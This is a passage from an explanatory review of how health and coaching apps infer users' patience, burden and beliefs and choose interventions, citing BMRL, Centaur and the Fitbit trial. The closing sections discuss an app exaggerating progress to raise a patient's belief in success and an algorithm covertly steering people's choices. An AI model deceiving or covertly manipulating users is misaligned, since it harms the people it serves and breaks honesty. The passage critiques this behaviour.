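The two-week log from the earlier burden example is a good test because its likelihood is already known. That patient exercised on five of ten days two steps from recovery and on all four days one step away. If the app simulates 1,000 such fortnights for each burden and keeps those with the same two counts, it would keep, on average, about 130 with a burden of 1, 170 with a burden of 1.5, 115 with a burden of 2 and five with a burden of 3. These numbers are in nearly the same proportions as the likelihoods from the formula, which the app doesn't need for the simulation.

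With longer logs, exact matches become rare, so the app has to accept approximate matches and choose which features to compare. If it compares only the number of sessions, it can't distinguish a patient who skips every other day from one who exercises for two weeks and then stops. Newer methods train a neural network on many simulated pairs of parameters and logs. The training is slow, but the network can then produce a posterior for each new patient almost immediately. If a patient's log is unlike any of the simulations, the posterior may be narrow but badly wrong. One safeguard is to simulate new logs from the posterior and check whether they resemble the patient's.

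### When the parameters drift

A patient's burden may rise during a flare-up and fall as the shoulder heals. An app that treats it as fixed keeps giving the first week's sessions as much weight as yesterday's. The usual remedy is to make the estimate a little less certain each day. Suppose the app estimates a burden of 1.67 with a standard deviation of 0.34, and true burdens typically move by 0.1 a day in an unpredictable direction. After two weeks without data, the standard deviation is

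√(0.34² + 14 × 0.1²) = 0.51

so new evidence has more influence than it would have had before the break.

The same idea works for the three kinds of user. A patient might have a 2% chance each day of turning into one of the other two kinds, perhaps because a bad week has destroyed their confidence. After two weeks without useful evidence, probabilities of 0.70, 0.07 and 0.23 would then become 0.57, 0.16 and 0.27, so the answers from the first day still count, but for less.

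If the model assumes that drift is too fast, the app discards useful evidence and treats ordinary noise as change. If it assumes that drift is too slow, the app keeps planning from estimates that are a month out of date. An app with many users can try several speeds on old logs and keep the one that best predicts the next day's behaviour. The model should also account for changes the app causes. If the app shows B convincing evidence that the sessions work, B's believed chance of success should rise, and the model should attribute that rise to the evidence rather than to random drift.

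### Whether another question is worth asking

Adaptive design picks the question that reveals most about the parameters, but a patient who is asked too much may delete the app. An answer is useful to the app only if it could change what the app does, so the comparison is

Gain from asking = expected value of the best help after the answer − value of the best help now − cost of the interruption

Suppose the app can offer three kinds of help, each of which works for only one of the three users. The right kind is worth as much to the patient as avoiding the burden of five sessions, and the wrong kind is worth nothing. The app has already asked about money and the chance of success, and could ask a third question about how much recovery matters to the patient. Suppose 80% of users like C would say it matters little, compared with 20% of users like A or B.

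| Question | Probabilities of A, B and C beforehand | Best help now | Best help after the answer, on average | Gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money task | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Chance of success | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Importance of recovery | 0.70, 0.07, 0.23 | 3.50 | 3.73 | 0.23 |

After the money task, asking about the chance of success has no value for this decision. Even if the patient gave a low chance, A would remain the most likely user at 45%, against 40% for B, so the app would offer the same help either way. The answer would still provide about 0.12 bits of information, so an app that sought only information would ask the question. Accounting for the burden of the interruption would rule it out. The third question is worth asking if the interruption burdens the patient less than about a quarter as much as a session does.

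A simpler approach is to give the assistant a bonus for reducing its uncertainty early. The health coach in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* sorts people into four types by health literacy and self-efficacy. In a simulator, a bonus in the first two turns raised the share of goals achieved from 93.5% to 97%. But the reported accuracy in identifying the user's type never exceeded 7.5%, while random guessing among four equally common types would be right 25% of the time. It therefore seems unlikely that the improvement came from knowing the user better. The study's pilot with seven real users did not test the bonus.

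### Learning from rejected advice

An assistant can also learn without asking anything, by making suggestions and seeing which ones the person takes. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023), built an early system of this kind. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has never seen this person tackle this problem, so it starts without knowing their rewards or their biases. In their model, the person first thinks of an action of their own, then chooses between it and the assistant's suggestion according to the softmax rule. The person compares the two actions' values as they perceive them, so a bias can make them reject good advice. The assistant plans as follows:

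1. Draw a possible user, with particular rewards and biases, from the current posterior.
2. Simulate a series of suggestions to that user, and record how good the result is by that user's own standards.
3. Repeat this many times, concentrating on the suggestions that have done best so far.
4. Make the suggestion with the best average result, observe the response and update the posterior.

The simulations form a branching tree. Those that reach the branch "rejected the museum" mainly involve users who would reject it, so the assistant plans its next suggestion for that kind of user. Its plan therefore takes into account what it would learn from each response.

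In the first experiment, simulated users planned a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. The experiment compared advice with several assistants that took over the planning, including one that first asked the questions it expected to be most informative. From 18 interactions onwards, users who received advice had significantly better trips than users of any of these assistants. A version that could both give advice and change the plan itself was ahead from eight interactions onwards, but it gave users less control.

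In the second experiment, users managed a stock of three products for 50 rounds, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand.

| Kind of help | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watches the user, infers their rewards, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advice, with the option of acting directly | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Takes over, knowing the true rewards | 187.6 |

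Advice closed about 97% of the gap between no help and help from an assistant that knew everything about the user's rewards. In both experiments, inferring the bias worked better than assuming that everyone or no one had it.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage in the day-trip experiment to users ignoring bad advice, since the assistant's estimates of their rewards were only slightly better than those of the assistants it was compared with. This is a sensible reason to prefer advice, but it depends on people recognising bad advice, and a patient may defer to a medical app. All the users were simulated and responded exactly as the assistant's model assumed. The assistant was also given the discount factor and the transition probabilities. The framework could treat impatience as another bias, but De Peuter and Kaski did not test this.

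A rejection can also mean that the person couldn't judge the suggestion. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add this possibility to the model:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × difficulty)))

The gain is how much better the proposal is for the user, and the difficulty grows with the size of the change. The parameter ρ sets how much the difficulty puts this user off, and κ sets how consistently they respond. A patient might turn down a whole new programme because it would take an hour to understand, but accept one new stretch.

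In the paper's illustration, a change of size d brings a gain of d and has a difficulty of d², with κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The user has a 50% chance of accepting a change of size 2. The most informative change for estimating ρ is about size 3, although the user would accept it only about 18% of the time. It provides roughly three times as much information as a change of size 2, because responses to large changes depend much more on ρ. An assistant that only suggests changes the user will probably accept therefore learns the user's limits slowly.

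The researchers tested whether an assistant should plan for such learning. In a two-step task with simulated users, the assistant could propose one of two good final results immediately or first propose an intermediate step. The user's acceptance or rejection of that step would reveal which result they preferred. An assistant that considered how the response would change its beliefs always tried the intermediate step, and reached the preferred result in 82% of 200 runs. An assistant that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn never tried the intermediate step, and succeeded in 56% of runs. In a longer task, also with simulated users, planning for learning helped when proposals were hard to judge but not when they were easy to judge.

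### Language models trained on human choices

All of these methods need a model of how people choose. Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, could supply one without anyone writing down equations. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues turned 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

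The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training. It gave the choices people made an average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments (both are geometric means, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods). It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama without this training in a familiar task with a new story, in a slot-machine game with a new number of machines, and in logical reasoning, which was absent from Centaur's training data.

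Critics doubt that Centaur makes these predictions by simulating human cognition. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with text that told it to always press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. Given only the sequence of past choices, it did better in two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices. However, it predicted best with the original instructions.

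Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, provide a partial answer. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic words. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so past choices alone can't explain their accuracy. The two results are compatible, because a model that uses the details of a task can still beat a weak model when those details are removed. Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters can match Centaur's 70 billion on new participants in familiar experiments, so one might run on a patient's phone. In unfamiliar experiments, only three of the 14 did better than the best language model without this training, and deciding whether to exercise a painful shoulder is likely to be unfamiliar.

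Another objection is that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet offer a theory of the mind.

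If an app only has to predict whether a patient will exercise tomorrow, its developers can ignore this dispute and check how accurate the forecasts are. The dispute matters when the app has to choose between kinds of help, because a model might correctly predict that A, B and C will all skip their exercises without containing any information about which of them would respond to evidence that the exercises work.

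Centaur's training data also don't link the same person's choices across tasks, so the model could not learn what someone's choices about money reveal about their other choices. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected linked data from 591 people, each of whom did tasks from two of four categories. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. It did better than Centaur and untrained language models on people outside its training data, and the improvement depended on using choices from the same person.

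However, the improvement was small. When predicting choices that involve risk or delay from a different category of task, Cross-Centaur assigned an average probability of 48.7% to the choices people actually made, compared with 47.9% for the best untrained model. The participants were real, but they did every task on a computer and typically finished in 36 minutes. Predicting a month of exercise from a money task is likely to be harder.

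An app could use such a model to simulate patients and test its advice before any real patient sees it. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Centaur as a stand-in for human participants and concluded that it is not yet ready for that role. Simulating patients for an adaptive assistant is particularly demanding, because the assistant searches for the advice that works best on the simulated patients and may find advice that works only on them.

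Using the language model's prediction as a prior is safer, because the patient's own behaviour can correct it. Suppose the model predicts that a new patient will exercise on 70% of days, and the app gives this prediction the weight of five days of data. If the patient then exercises on three of the first ten days, the forecast falls to (3.5 + 3) / (5 + 10), or 43%. With a weight of 100 days, the forecast would still be 66%. Even after four weeks at the same rate, it would be 61%, about twice the patient's actual rate.

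## How an assistant acts on the estimates and what errors cost

After an app estimates why a patient skips exercises, it has to choose what help to offer and on which day, even though the estimates are partly wrong. Some errors don't change that choice, but others leave the patient without help that would have worked.

### Changing the patient's decision problem

Nofshin and colleagues call their approach Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL). The patient solves their own MDP, as in the running example, and the assistant has a separate MDP whose state is the patient's progress and most recent action. Each day the assistant can raise the patient's γ, reduce the burden or do nothing. It receives a positive reward when the patient reaches the goal and a negative reward when the patient drops out or the assistant intervenes.

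*Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* suggests raising γ through episodic future thinking, in which people imagine a future event as though it were happening now. A patient might picture lifting a grandchild with the injured arm. A badge, a motivational message or cash could offset the burden. The paper also suggests graphs of progress to raise the patient's estimate of their chance of success, and multi-day streaks to give the patient more to lose by quitting.

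In both papers, the effect lasts for one decision, and then the parameter returns to its usual value. This simplifies the assistant's planning but leaves out habituation, the tendency of repeated messages to lose their effect.

The patient model is a chain of states from the start of the programme to recovery, with a separate state for dropping out. Exercising has a burden and may move the patient one step forward. Skipping may move them one step back or cause them to drop out. The running example is a short version of this chain without the risks of skipping.

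### Where help makes a difference

Suppose the default patient, with γ = 0.6, is on a longer programme. The app can raise γ by 0.2 for a day or halve the burden of that day's session. As in the chain model, the patient responds to the changed parameter as though it were permanent. Without choice noise, the patient's decisions are:

| Steps from recovery | No help | γ raised to 0.8 | Burden halved | What the app should do |
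|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Skips | Skips | Skips | Nothing |
| 3 | Skips | Exercises | Exercises | Offer the cheaper help |
| 1 or 2 | Exercises | Exercises | Exercises | Nothing |

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the assistant's best policy in the chain model always has these three windows, although some may be empty. The assistant does not intervene when the patient is far from the goal, because no available help is enough, or when the patient is close to it and needs no help. It intervenes in between, unless the penalty for helping is so high that it is better to wait until the patient is nearer the goal and needs fewer interventions to finish.

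The middle window varies greatly in size. In one of the paper's examples, a very impatient person (γ = 0.1) with a burden of 2 can be helped only at the last step before the goal. When the burden is 0.3, help works in all four earlier states, and the person manages the last step alone.

The policy can leave new patients without help, because they start farthest from recovery. If a patient starts four steps away, the app in the table would do nothing, and the patient would never get close enough for its help to work. A designer would need a stronger kind of help, such as a much easier first routine. Raising γ has a limit, because even someone who did not discount the future at all would not begin the routine from six steps away, given the other default values. Reducing the burden has no such limit in the model, because a session can become enjoyable for its own sake.

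The three windows also mean that the app's parameter estimates don't have to be exact. Any estimate of γ between about 0.48 and 0.65 leads to the plan in the table. With an estimate of 0.7, the app wrongly predicts that the patient will manage alone from three steps away. With an estimate of 0.45, it wrongly predicts that neither kind of help would be enough. In both cases, it does nothing for a patient it could have helped.

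Estimates that match a patient's past behaviour can still lead the app to choose the wrong intervention. Users A, B and C all skip exercise when they are two steps from recovery, but raising γ by 0.2 gets only A to exercise, and halving the burden works only for C. Neither works for B, who doubts the sessions will help. The app therefore needs to distinguish A from C, but it doesn't need a precise estimate of A's impatience.

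Nofshin and colleagues call two models of a person "AI equivalent" if both give the assistant the same best action in every state, even when they predict different behaviour from the person. They prove that any model with a three-window policy is equivalent to some chain. Such models include ones in which people become less likely to drop out as they near the goal, and ones in which either pain or low motivation can cause a sudden exit. They also include models of people on whom help backfires, because the assistant should leave these people alone, just as it should if help had no effect.

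### How the method did on simulated people

The researchers tested the method in 200 trials, each with one simulated person and 15 episodes, or runs through the problem. They compared it with several other strategies. A model-free strategy learned the value of each intervention directly from experience. A model-based strategy learned how often each intervention led to each next state, without representing the person's reasons. Another strategy always raised γ, and another always reduced the burden.

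When the simulated people followed the chain model, the chain method needed the fewest episodes to come close to the performance of an assistant that knew everything. The model-free method needed hundreds of episodes to do better than acting at random. On larger grids of states, the model-based method was no better than random even after 15 episodes because it had more transitions to learn, whereas the chain always has eleven parameters.

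These results exclude simulated people whom even the all-knowing assistant could not get to the goal. Fifteen episodes is also generous, because a patient usually rehabilitates a given injury once, so an app may not get a second episode.

To make the test harder, the researchers made the people differ from the model in one way at a time. The table gives the assistant's average reward in the sixth episode for some of these tests. Numbers closer to zero are better, and "best rival" is the strongest of the other methods.

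| What differs from the model | Small difference: chain | Best rival | Large difference: chain | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal varies | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Discount factor varies | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Chance of progress varies | −5.8 | −15.2 | −19.4 | −17.9 |
| Person chooses noisily | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Burden varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
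| Distance to dropping out is wrong | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Distance to the goal is wrong | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

With small differences, the chain method had the best average in ten of the twelve tests (nine according to the paper's text). With large differences, it led in seven, and some of those leads were well within the margin of error.

Every method, including the all-knowing assistant, performed worse when the burden varied. In the harder version, the burden could move by up to 2.5 in either direction at each step. A session with an average burden of 1 could then range from 3.5 on the worst days to -1.5 on the best, when it would be a pleasure. An assistant that works from the average can't plan well for such a person. The researchers suggest adding signs of the day's burden, such as mood, to the state. This favours asking a quick daily question about pain over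 estimating the patient's average burden more precisely.

The chain method did clearly worse than a rival in only one case, when the assistant had a wrong measure of distance to the goal. The simulated person moved around a grid, and the assistant misjudged the goal's location. Misjudging how close the person was to dropping out did less harm. A therapy app may therefore gain more from a reliable measure of how far the shoulder has recovered than from another question about patience.

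The test of choice noise was milder than it looks. At the highest temperature, 0.2, the default patient two steps from recovery would exercise on 97% of days, compared with 67% in the running example. The researchers also did not combine several differences in one person, although real patients would have several at once.

### Turning a surveyed k into γ

To turn the k from the money questions into a γ for planning, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, propose the conversion

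γ = 1 / (1 + k)

They chose it to avoid missed interventions, which they consider worse than unnecessary ones. Unnecessary messages annoy patients, but patients who don't get a message when they need it may not reach their goal.

Suppose a patient who discounts hyperbolically can take a small reward now, such as an evening of television, or wait D steps for the goal. The goal keeps 1/(1 + kD) of its value under hyperbolic discounting and 1/(1 + k)^D under the exponential stand-in. These are equal for a wait of one step, but for longer waits the exponential value is lower because (1 + k)^D is larger than 1 + kD. With k = 0.1 and a wait of 30 steps, the goal keeps 25% of its value under hyperbolic discounting and 6% under the stand-in. The gap is wider still when both rewards are further away, because the extra wait for the goal then matters less to the hyperbolic discounter, while its effect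 in the exponential model stays the same.

The stand-in is therefore never more patient than the real person. Whenever the real person would give in to the television, the stand-in gives in too, so the app detects that the person needs help. But the app also gives some unnecessary help. If the television is worth 10% of the goal, for example, the real person would wait the 30 steps but the stand-in would not, so the app might send a message.

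Any smaller γ would also avoid missed interventions but would cause more false alarms. An older conversion, γ = exp(−k), has this drawback because it gives a smaller γ, such as 0.37 instead of 0.50 for k = 1.

The proof assumes that k is correct, that each action has a certain result, and that the person faces no burden along the way and chooses without noise. It also assumes that the app models its help as able to raise γ to 1. Otherwise the app might detect that a patient needs help but withhold it because it predicts the help would not work, as happened with the estimate of 0.45.

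Moore and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions in simulations of 1,000 random worlds with 8 to 20 states each. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, faced burdens and chose with a little noise, and the assistant had to learn the transitions. An assistant using the fixed γ earned more reward than one using a hyperbolic model with the correct k.

This is surprising, because the hyperbolic model predicted people's action values more accurately. Given the true transitions, it did about as well as an all-knowing assistant. With learned transitions, it made few mistakes, but more of them were the serious kind, in which the assistant assumed that a person would reach the goal without help. The exponential model tends to favour helping, which protects it while its learned transitions are still inaccurate. It also needs far less computation, since the hyperbolic model averages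 over hundreds of exponential ones.

Besides the shape of discounting, the assistants differed in how effective they assumed help to be. Those with a fixed γ assumed that help had its maximum effect, while the hyperbolic one used the true, often weaker effect. The penalty for intervening was only 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for a distraction, so a tendency to intervene was a good strategy. Some of the exponential model's advantage may therefore come from its optimism about help. Always intervening did poorly, though, because about 80% of the time it interrupted people who didn't need help.

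Fixing γ also worked better than learning it from behaviour, especially in early episodes and when the goal was near. When the goal was distant, the fixed value described people less well, so the researchers suggest using it as a prior and updating it. The simulated people never reversed their preferences, so these tests don't cover a patient who plans on Sunday to exercise and then skips it on Monday.

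### Days, weeks and steps

Converting k to γ is easy to get wrong because the result depends on the model's time step. A k of 0.1 per day equals 0.7 per week. With a daily step, γ is 1/1.1, or 0.909, which compounds to 0.513 over seven days. With a weekly step, γ is 1/1.7, or 0.588. The same patient therefore looks more impatient in a model with daily steps, and the gap grows with the delay.

| Value left of a delayed reward | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 28 days |
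|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, k = 0.1 per day | 0.909 | 0.588 | 0.263 |
| Daily step, γ = 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Weekly step, γ = 0.588 | | 0.588 | 0.120 |

Either step is valid. With each, the exponential curve matches the hyperbola after one step and discounts too steeply after that. The step should be the time between the patient's decisions, which is a day in the running example. Putting a daily k into a weekly model is the dangerous mistake. It gives γ = 0.909 per week, or about 0.986 per day, and the app would then miss patients who need help.

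Moore and colleagues ran simulations with values of k from 0.1 to 5 per step. These values are very high for a daily step compared with those in earlier sections.

| Person | k per day | γ for a daily step |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the higher-income survey, for $100 | 0.011 | 0.99 |
| Highest score on the Monetary Choice Questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Median hungry participant, for chocolate | 0.33 | 0.75 |
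| Default patient in the running example | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Patient who just gives up two steps from recovery | 2.4 | 0.29 |
| Simulated people | 0.1 to 5 | 0.91 to 0.17 |

The researchers drew k evenly from their range, so only about 3% of the simulated people had a k that the questionnaire could record. Each step would have to last about nine days for someone with the survey's average k to reach the bottom of the range, and seven months for them to reach the middle.

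At low values of k, the older conversion slightly outperformed the new one. The researchers consider this unimportant because people with low k are far-sighted and rarely need help with distant goals, and because the two conversions hardly differ for them.

A k measured for the wrong kind of reward can do more harm than the wrong formula. Suppose the app converts the average k for $100 into γ = 0.99, but the patient's real γ for exercise is 0.6. With the other values at their defaults, the model predicts that the patient will exercise unaided from five steps away. In fact the patient stops at three steps away. That is the only place where the app's help would work, and the app offers none. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that k describes how the patient discounts recovery. Moore and colleagues leave open how accurately surveys can measure k for this purpose.

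### Explicit parameters or direct prediction

An app could avoid all of these conversions by predicting how people respond to each kind of help, without estimating why they skip. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this approach so far, a trial that randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to one of four groups for 60 days. The control group received no additional messages. The other three groups received one message a day, in the morning or afternoon, on one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of activity.

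One group received random messages. For another, a fixed rule chose messages based on a survey at the start, so people who scored low on planning, for example, received more messages about planning. For the last group, an algorithm predicted which of the 12 combinations of theme and time would raise each person's steps most over the next 24 hours. The researchers retrained it weekly on data from everyone in the group.

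| Extra daily steps from the algorithm, compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Survey-based messages | 238 | 135 |

All the differences in the first month were statistically significant. In the second month, only the advantage over no messages was significant, and the researchers had not planned that comparison as one of their four primary ones. The survey-based rule did no better than random messages in either month. Only 7,711 people had enough data for the analysis.

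The researchers conclude that a single survey can't account for changes in people's circumstances. This may be part of the explanation, but the characteristics that most influenced their algorithm (earlier step patterns, weight and age) were also fixed. The algorithm learned from data how people with those characteristics respond, whereas the survey rule was based on the assumption that people need messages about their weakest area. The rule often sent suggestions about using people's surroundings, which got the lowest ratings, apparently because some people had no pavements or stairs nearby.

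This is a warning for any app that chooses a remedy directly from a parameter, because a low γ doesn't prove that imagining the future will help. The survey doesn't test BMRL, though, since it did not measure discounting or burden, and nobody used the answers to solve a decision problem.

Direct prediction has also worked in education. In a trial with 7,750 children, *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* found that recommendations based on what similar users liked raised engagement by 60% in one section of an English-learning app and by 14% across the app. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a tutor's effect on exam scores to students practising longer and making more attempts. A therapy app also needs to sustain effort, and neither system had to estimate anyone's discount factor.

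Such systems still need a measure of success, and a convenient measure may be wrong. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes an app for reducing salt that counts a message as successful if the user opens the app within 30 minutes. The researchers point out that someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app, so the algorithm would count messages to that person as unsuccessful. The Fitbit algorithm similarly aimed to increase the next day's steps, and its designers think this may be why its advantage shrank.

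A model of how help affects later behaviour can deal with such delays. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model a patient's capacity for engaging with treatment:

capacity tomorrow = a × capacity today + b (if the app makes a recommendation) + c (if the patient follows it) + noise

The softmax rule then converts capacity into the chance that the patient follows the next recommendation. Suppose a = 0.9, b = −0.3 and c = 0.2, so that every recommendation is tiring but following it makes up for some of the strain. Suppose also that the chance of following a recommendation is 50% at a capacity of 0, and that there is no noise. If the app recommends a session every day, as it would if it considered only that day's response, the patient eventually follows about 5% of recommendations. If it recommends one every other day, they follow about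 23% and do roughly twice as many sessions in total.

In simulations, an algorithm that learned this model did much better than the other methods for the patients it served worst. Their average loss, compared with the best possible plan, was between a third and a half of the loss under the next-best method. Simpler methods were good enough for some types of patient. The researchers fitted the model to data from a real trial on sedentary behaviour and then used it to generate the simulated patients. This favours an algorithm that assumes the same model. The algorithm also assumes that the app observes the patient's capacity every day through check-ins, but tired patients may be the first to stop answering.

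These parameters are explicit, but they differ from those in the running example because the patient in this model doesn't plan. A model only has to represent what matters for choosing how to help. If messages wear patients out, this fatigue may matter more than their discount factor.

Nofshin argues for explicit parameters because they need less data from each person and experts can inspect them. The argument about data is strong for a small clinic but weak for a company like Google. The direct methods that did badly in the BMRL simulations learned from one person at a time, whereas the Fitbit algorithm pooled the responses of thousands. The argument about inspection holds at any scale, but only if the parameters are right. For example, a clinician who reads that a patient is impatient may act on that even if the real problem is pain.

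No trial of BMRL with real people had reported results by December 2026. In 2025, Nofshin described an ongoing study of whether it improves behaviour among language learners, who, like patients, must make an effort now for a distant reward, but are easier to recruit. The closest evidence comes from the step-goal trial, but any varying goal might have worked as well there.

Direct prediction currently has better evidence from real users, and an app with thousands of patients should probably start with it. Explicit parameters are more promising when there are few patients, when the help is new and has no past responses to learn from, or when its effects take weeks to appear. An app can also add its estimates of patience and burden to a direct predictor's inputs, and keep them only if they improve the choice of help.

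### Who decides that a parameter is wrong

Nofshin and colleagues call a person's decision problem "maladapted" if the best policy for it doesn't lead to the person's stated goal. By this definition, a low γ is a fault only when it keeps someone from reaching their stated goal.

User C wants to recover, but not enough to start the sessions. If C told a therapist that recovery was the goal, C's low valuation of recovery counts as maladapted. But C may have said so out of politeness, or may have since learned how much the sessions hurt. Quitting is then a reasonable decision, and an app that treats it as a symptom overrules the patient.

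The designer settles this question by choosing the assistant's rewards before any patient uses it. In the chain model, dropping out has a positive value for the person but a negative one for the assistant. The app in *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* receives a reward of 1 for every session and −1 for every day without one, however burdensome the session is for the patient. These rewards give the app no incentive to suggest rest if the patient's shoulder flares up. A designer could subtract the patient's burden from the app's reward, but would then have to decide how much the patient's present discomfort counts against their future health.

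Nofshin and colleagues set conditions for using BMRL: the assistant must not manipulate people, only people who already have a long-term goal should use it, and it must not change that goal. They also ask developers to consider fairness between groups of users. These conditions rule out an app that persuades a patient to adopt a new goal, but they give little guidance on which methods the app may use to reach the existing one.

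In an example from the 2022 paper, a far-sighted user correctly believes that a session has a 60% chance of success. Near the goal, the app's best policy is to raise that belief. Honest graphs of progress would not raise a belief that is already correct, so the app would have to exaggerate. The model has no penalty for false beliefs, so it scores a patient's exercise the same whether or not a lie prompted it.

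In an international competition, researchers designed ways of allocating rewards to covertly steer real people towards one of two options. Each participant made 100 choices, and each option held 25 rewards of one cent. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an algorithm that gave the favoured option's rewards in an easily noticed pattern and broke the pattern whenever the participant tried the other option. Participants chose the favoured option about 70% of the time. Those who resisted the steering earned about 28 cents, compared with 25 for the rest.

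These people wanted to collect as many rewards as possible. The algorithm did not change that goal but worked against it without their knowledge. A rule against changing people's goals would not have protected them, so an assistant also needs a rule that its influence must serve the person's goal and that the person must be able to find out about that influence.

Steering people doesn't require estimates of their parameters either. The pattern algorithm relied on a general idea about what attracts people, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that it beat every other entry in the competition. But *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' paper, concludes that quantitative models of choice were the most successful way to shape behaviour. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* reports that the researchers consider ethical frameworks essential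 for using such tools.

The danger for therapy is easy to overstate, because the two options in the competition were otherwise identical and the stakes were a few cents. Steering someone into a painful exercise is much harder. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges was close to zero after correction for unpublished failures. But an assistant that learns from each patient's responses will keep doing whatever works, including exaggerating if that works.

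A practical safeguard is to use only help that would still work if the patient knew exactly what the app was doing. A patient can agree to picture a pain-free summer before each session, or to book Monday's session with a friend, and both may help even though the purpose is obvious. An inflated progress bar stops working once the patient learns that it is inflated, and the patient may then stop believing the accurate graphs too.
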